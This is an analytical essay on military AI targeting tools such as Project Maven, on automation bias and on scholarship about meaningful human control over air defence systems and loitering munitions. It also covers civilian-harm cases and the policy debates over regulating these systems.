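The Pentagon began Project Maven to sort its drone video, which exceeded four million hours by 2019. The project's main product today is the Maven Smart System, a program built by Palantir. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system marks a possible target with a yellow box on a map or video. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

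The published accuracy figures come from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could recognise a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow or cloud. A targeting officer told Bloomberg that Maven made it possible to approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Central Command's chief technology officer said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations and that the software only helped to find targets. The software has improved a great deal since, so the accuracy figures are almost certainly out of date, but faster approval is still one of its selling points.

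CSIS thinks that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. In exercises, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project at its start, says that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, software that gathers the data could give them more time to analyse it.

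The figures don't quite support this. Three percent of 2,000 people's time equals the full-time work of 60 analysts. A cell of 20 people who did nothing but analysis would have a third of that for the same number of targets. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell specifically, and the software now does some of the analysis too. But the saving in staff seems too large to have come entirely from paperwork.

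The United States used Maven much more heavily in the war it began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed.

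On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it as one. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role, but that a preliminary military assessment found the site on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. An old map can also mislead a planner who doesn't use AI, but a command that approves a thousand targets in a day has little chance of noticing that one of its maps is wrong, so it may not be possible to separate the human error from the technology.

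Maven also shows how the focus on killer robots shapes the rules. Since late 2024 the system has included Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which can help users list and rank targets. According to CSIS, Anthropic's terms restricted using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Both sides fought hard over autonomous weapons, yet according to press reports the Pentagon was using Claude through Maven in Iran.

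### What Ukraine adds

Between 90 and 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use Kropyva, a tablet application that volunteers developed in 2014. It sends the coordinates of a target to the nearest artillery battery. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that his company's software does most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he has an obvious interest in people believing this. Much less is known about Russia. State media reported in 2018 that the army would soon adopt an automated command system called Acacia-M, but it is unclear how much the army has used such systems since.

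The Ukrainian case supports the call for a change of focus less clearly than Gaza does. Nadibaidze and colleagues cannot say whether some of the Ukrainian systems use AI, and some experts call them traditional software. The systems also do a familiar job, since armies have long passed coordinates to their guns, and many of the targets are military vehicles and positions near a front line. But Ukraine and Russia are both fielding increasingly autonomous drones. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who has studied Ukraine's military AI, reports that operators may have only two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging it. At that speed, the human in the loop risks becoming a formality, and a decision support system becomes harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon.

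### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the instruments. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it anyway.

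In a larger experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some support to armies that propose training as the remedy. But neither experiment tested targeting officers or involved decisions that put lives at risk.

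A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, also cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, suggests that automation bias depends on how hard the advice is to verify. An officer can easily check a tank in a yellow box by looking at the picture, but a rating of 85 based on years of phone records is far harder to check. Maven's tank detector and Lavender may therefore pose quite different risks, even though both are decision support systems.

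The term "automation bias" also doesn't fit part of what the sources describe in Gaza. If commanders tell their staff to treat a list as an order, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is obeying the commander, whatever the officer thinks of the machine. Training the officer to be sceptical would do little good, so the commander would have to change the order.

### The case for staying with autonomous weapons

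Autonomous weapons are already in use, and the UN talks about them finally have a text to work on, which Human Rights Watch praised in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) for combining prohibitions and regulations. Campaigners therefore have reason to be wary of shifting attention to decision support systems now. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the United States, which opposed a binding treaty, also worried that one would be too narrow because it would not cover many other military uses of AI. Much the same argument supports studying decision support systems, and a government can use it to avoid any binding rules. But how diplomats might use the argument gives researchers no reason to ignore the software.

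A more difficult objection is that nobody could regulate "decision support" as such. The definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues quote covers any model-based procedure that helps people at any level of command to decide. That includes software that schedules lorry repairs, so a treaty on all of it would be hopeless. States could instead regulate a particular function, such as nominating individual people as targets, though even this is contentious. Brad Boyd, whom the 2024 report cites, thinks it unsafe to let AI nominate targets, particularly when there is little time to correct errors. John Tramazzo sees nothing inherently wrong with it, because commanders must vet every target, whatever its source. They disagree mostly about whether commanders vet targets properly. A rule could address that by setting a minimum standard of review for any strike on a person, however that person was nominated.

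Others hold that the software could help armed forces obey the law. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that the controversy over autonomous weapons had obscured this benefit. Many unlawful or tragic strikes happen because planners lack information, because civilians arrive at the last minute, or because people see what they expect to see. Margulies wanted armies to use AI to warn of all three. At Minab, for example, a program that compared old maps with recent satellite images might have flagged the school. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also said that faster analysis may help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians.

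This is the best of the three replies, but it is about what armies could do with AI. Nearly all the published figures are about software that looks for things to strike, not software that looks for reasons to cancel a strike. Researchers quoted in Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* say the promised fall in civilian casualties is far from what has happened in Gaza. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, likewise found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017 and civilian harm then rose. That doesn't prove Maven caused the rise, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier the same year and still keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

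One strike that Shabibi describes shows the problem better than the totals do. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. He lost an arm and the other two died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software was apparently right that there was a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside. Without the detection, there might have been no attack.

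### Evidence that would help to decide

Most of this dispute depends on whether human approval changes the outcome. If reviewers reliably catch the software's mistakes, decision support systems are very different from autonomous weapons, and the treaty talks are right to focus on the latter. If they don't, the difference is largely a formality, and a treaty that relies on it will fail to cover a great deal of killing. An army's approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes, because officers could approve 99 percent of recommendations out of inattention or because the recommendations are excellent.

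A better test would be to slip known false targets into the queue during exercises and count how many the officers reject when given 20 seconds, 45 seconds or two minutes. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. Armed forces could run the test cheaply and publish the results without revealing how the software works.

Finding out whether the software spares civilians requires comparing similar strikes with and without it, under the same rules of engagement and with casualty counts from outside the military. This is getting harder as Maven spreads, and once every unit uses it, there will be no current strikes without it to compare. Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October, the US Marine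 Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

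## How algorithmic warfare is studied, and what is missing

Armed forces hold the best evidence on whether human approval changes anything, but they seldom let researchers see it. Scholars have had to study the subject in other ways, each better suited to some questions than others. An air defence system on a warship is a convenient example.

Strategic analysts ask what a ship's captain has reason to do. Suppose a captain who waits will certainly lose the ship if an alert is real, and losing it would be 10,000 times worse than shooting down a stray drone. The captain should then let the system fire automatically if one alert in a thousand is real, but wait if only one in a million is. This reasoning explains why navies in tense waters switch to automatic mode even when nobody wants a war. But the answer depends on the share of alerts that are real, which analysts usually have to guess.

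Lawyers and philosophers ask what the captain ought to do and who should answer for a mistake. They can show that a practice breaks a rule without knowing how common the practice is. But their conclusions depend on how they first describe the machine. Two lawyers can read the same treaty and disagree because one assumes the operator has time to judge the target and the other assumes the operator has only six seconds.

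Researchers who study practices try to supply that description by asking what crews do on an ordinary watch and what the crews have stopped checking. Bode and her colleagues work this way because they think such habits can turn into norms. The approach works well for detecting changes that nobody decided on, but less well for explaining why a habit spread.

Critical scholars of technology ask who built a system, who profits from it and whom it treats as a threat. Suchman's article on American claims of precision is an example. These scholars connect subjects that other researchers study separately, such as a company's sales pitch and a drone strike. Much of their work is interpretation of documents and speeches, so readers who don't share their suspicions may not find it convincing.

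### AutoNorms and the two weapons studies

AutoNorms began as a criticism of earlier research on norms, which had tied them too closely to international law and diplomatic forums, according to the project's record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The project's aim was to study norms in four "contexts of practice": the military, the international political debate, civilian research that armed forces can also use (on self-driving cars, for example), and the popular imagination.

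The project chose to study the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Bode explains that these countries had invested most in weaponised AI or had the most developed AI and robotics industries, so they were most likely to influence norms. The project combined five methods: a database of weapons, interviews, participant observation, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes. Bode hoped that together these methods would reveal practices that researchers can't find in written texts.

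The choice of countries made sense in 2019, but much of the evidence on military AI in use has since come from Israel and Ukraine. The four-country opinion survey covered France and India instead of China and Russia, so it does not measure public opinion in two of the states the project had singled out.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. Eleven were short-range systems that serve as a last line of defence, eleven protected a wider area and six were built to stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts recorded each system's automated functions and how upgrades had changed them, using manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, think tank reports, news articles and existing databases.

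Nobody publishes a figure for human control, so the researchers used two rough substitutes: the time between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets a system could handle at once. Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets simultaneously.

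These figures are about machines. To find out what happens to crews, Bode and Watts examined three airliner shootdowns and two incidents in which American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The *Vincennes* case shows how a system can contribute to a mistake without breaking down. The ship's Aegis combat system first labelled the Iranian airliner 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131 to match the one used by a nearby frigate, the *Sides*. The old number went to an American navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, which appears to explain the false report that the airliner was descending.

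The captain of the *Vincennes* fired four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The *Sides*, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Pentagon found that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors. Bode and Watts object to blaming "human error" alone in such cases, since the design gave people a job they could hardly do. The contrast with the *Sides* supports them, though only partly, because the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

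Bode and Watts conclude that air defence crews have moved from active control to passive supervision. In their view, operators control a weapon meaningfully only if they understand how it chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can question its output and stop the attack. Bode and Watts think crews often don't meet these conditions and that states have quietly come to accept this.

The accidents are good evidence that control can fail, but they don't show that anyone considers the result acceptable. The study's strongest evidence of acceptance comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. If even the leading opponents of autonomous weapons accept these systems, some standard has probably become established. But the campaign's reasons were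 that the systems shoot at munitions, work in fairly controlled surroundings and let a human override them, so it may simply have judged missile defence tolerable on its merits.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) applied the same method to 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, with case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. These weapons are a harder test because armies appear to have used them against people and in cities. Bode and Watts argue that the weapons' growing range and flight time make it harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force, which may make human control "more nominal than meaningful".

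The two researchers found references to AI in only two of the weapons, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. This supports the survey's decision to include older kinds of automation, because most of the problems the researchers describe would exist without machine learning.

### Inside a Dutch army unit

Gould, Hoijtink, Jaarsma and Davies had inside evidence that Bode and Watts lacked. The released files on the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), the Dutch army's pandemic data unit, include orders, minutes and emails between its commanders, the defence ministry's lawyers and senior officers. According to IRW, the unit brought together data scientists, programmers and behavioural analysts. On the first day, their commander told them to prepare for experiments because "we are reinventing ourselves".

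The four researchers used "assemblage thinking", which treats a military capability as a loose arrangement of people, software, rules and habits. Somebody has to hold the arrangement together, so moments when it might break down are especially revealing. The lawyers' warnings were such a moment for the LIMC. The researchers could follow how the unit dealt with the objections, while an outsider who had read only the *NRC* story would have known that it broke the rules but not how it kept operating.

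The study attributes the unit's survival partly to informality, but informal dealings leave the fewest records. Corridor conversations don't appear in released files, and officials decide what those files include. The researchers may therefore have underestimated the role of informality. The study's method also isn't designed to establish whether the unit's models worked, which an engineer would probably ask first.

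### Gaps in the reading list

The survey's reference list suggests that in 2023 the field was still far from the interdisciplinary agenda the survey proposes. By this report's rough count, based on titles and places of publication, about 25 of the 140 items are mainly about law and around 20 are about fiction, images or popular ideas of AI. Roboticists and computer scientists wrote only about ten. The list contains no laboratory experiments on how people use automated advice, although that question is central to the dispute over human approval. It also omits John Hawley's research on Patriot crews, which Bode and Watts cited repeatedly in 2021.

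All but one of the titles the survey lists are in English, and the other is in German. The list includes official papers from the United States and Russia but none from China. Every book with a stated place of publication came out in Europe or North America. Several items study China or Russia, but mostly from outside those countries. Chinese officers have written a good deal about what they call "intelligentised" warfare, but the list shows little sign of it. This is probably because a review in an English-language journal mostly reviews English-language scholarship. A lack of language skills can't be the reason, because Nadibaidze and Qiao-Franco helped with Russian and Chinese sources for the loitering munitions study.

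### Secrecy, breadth and choice of cases

Bode and Watts acknowledge how little outsiders can know. States keep technical capabilities secret, companies and governments use "autonomous" to mean different things, and the rules under which crews may fire are rarely public. Armies and manufacturers are also unlikely to publicise failed tests. Bode and Watts therefore call the entries in their air defence catalogue indicative rather than definite.

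Manufacturers' claims are a particular problem. In a 2023 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Bode and Watts quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade munition. He said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Maximum range figures can also mislead because, as Justin Bronk, an air power specialist who read a draft of the air defence study, pointed out, companies measure them against large, slow-turning aircraft such as tankers.

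Some conclusions depend less than others on accurate data. If a system's published response time is six seconds and the true figure is twelve, a person still has no time to deliberate. A claim about how often crews use automatic mode would need more accurate data than the catalogues provide. Publishing the data helps because other specialists can correct mistakes. The entries for all 24 loitering munitions are public in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023).

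Faced with secrecy, Utrecht University researchers want to study what algorithms have done in war, including the harm to civilians, rather than what the technology might do one day. This produces evidence about real use, but only for attacks that somebody has managed to investigate.

Another objection is that a term covering both a Phalanx gun and a Dutch data unit can't explain much. The two weapons studies partly answer this. Bode and Watts found similar pressure on operators of air defence systems and loitering munitions, which are very different weapons. That suggests a general cause, though they did both studies with the same kinds of sources. The Dutch unit doesn't fit the pattern, since it had no weapon to control. The explanations come from narrower ideas, such as how many seconds an operator has or how easily someone can check an output.

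Critics may also suspect these researchers of choosing cases that suit them. The air defence study appeared in collaboration with Drone Wars UK and the loitering munitions study with Article 36, both of which campaign on these weapons. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Both studies recommend new international law, and every case the air defence study examines in detail is a disaster. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, as in ship self-defence. A fair test of that claim would have to include missiles that a machine stopped and a person would have missed, as well as the occasions when a ship fired at the wrong aircraft.

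As a precaution, Bode and Watts included Iron Dome and the Phalanx in their catalogue because others considered those systems unproblematic. Secrecy also partly explains the choice of disasters, since governments seldom publish detailed accounts of operations that went well. A handful of accidents is enough to refute the claim that an operator at the console guarantees control, but not to show that control is usually meaningless, which is how many readers will understand the title of the 2021 study. Watts and Ølgaard now want a more consciously "critical" approach. That would help counter marketing, but it could make the selection problem worse unless researchers also look for cases where the machines did better.

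### Later research

Much of the later work is less about the weapon and more about the people and institutions around it. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) collects essays from a seminar in The Hague. The contributors, who include Bode and Schwarz, pay more attention to technology companies and to the stories that make military AI seem inevitable.

Marijn Hoijtink, who also worked on the Dutch study, writes there about Ukraine, whose digital minister said he wanted to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab". Hoijtink argues that armed forces protect their work from criticism by calling it an experiment, because they can then describe any failure as a lesson. She adds that experimentation blurs the line between developing a technology and using it in war. This makes the LIMC look less peculiar to the Netherlands. But much of her evidence is statements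 by politicians and businesspeople, who have reasons to talk up innovation. It doesn't establish that Ukrainian units take more risks with AI than they otherwise would, and an army facing invasion may have no better-tested weapon available.

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller's January 2026 collection deals with an earlier stage, the decision to go to war. In 2024 they had identified four complications: machines might displace human judgement, leaders might trust them too readily, their advice might be impossible to explain, and they might disrupt the organisations that make the decision. The related *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), from the Australian National University, draws on nine disciplines, including psychology, engineering and mathematics, which is much closer to the mixture the survey called for. But evidence is even scarcer at this stage, because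 cabinets are more secretive than weapons crews and few known decisions to go to war have involved AI.

Bode and her colleagues have moved from observing practices to trying to change them. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) lists 54 recommended practices, drawn from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people, including lawyers, engineers and Jack Shanahan, the retired American general who oversaw Project Maven. The project prefers the term "human agency" to "human control" and defines it as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to affect how the system is used. At a UN meeting in June, Bode (2026) presented this as a remedy for control that exists only in name.

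The list follows a system through nine stages, from the first plans to retirement. Eleven of the practices apply before development starts, and only six apply while commanders and crews are using the system. This is a change from 2021, when Bode and Watts held that the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use was decisive. The AutoPractices Project takes the participants' emphasis on early stages as a sign that those stages are important. The emphasis may also reflect who took part. Most of the 37 people who agreed to be named are researchers or policy specialists, and an air defence crew might have produced a different list.

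The practices also assume that the people using the system intend to obey humanitarian law. They would help an officer who lacks the time or training to check a target, but would do little to help one ordered to approve names quickly, as reportedly happened in Gaza.

One proposal is for armed forces to record information while a system is in use, as flight recorders do on airliners, and compare it afterwards with what they expected. These recordings would help researchers as well as armies, since they could show how long operators looked at a target and how often they overruled the machine. Civil aviation investigators usually publish their findings, but the 54 practices do not require armed forces to show the recordings to anyone outside.
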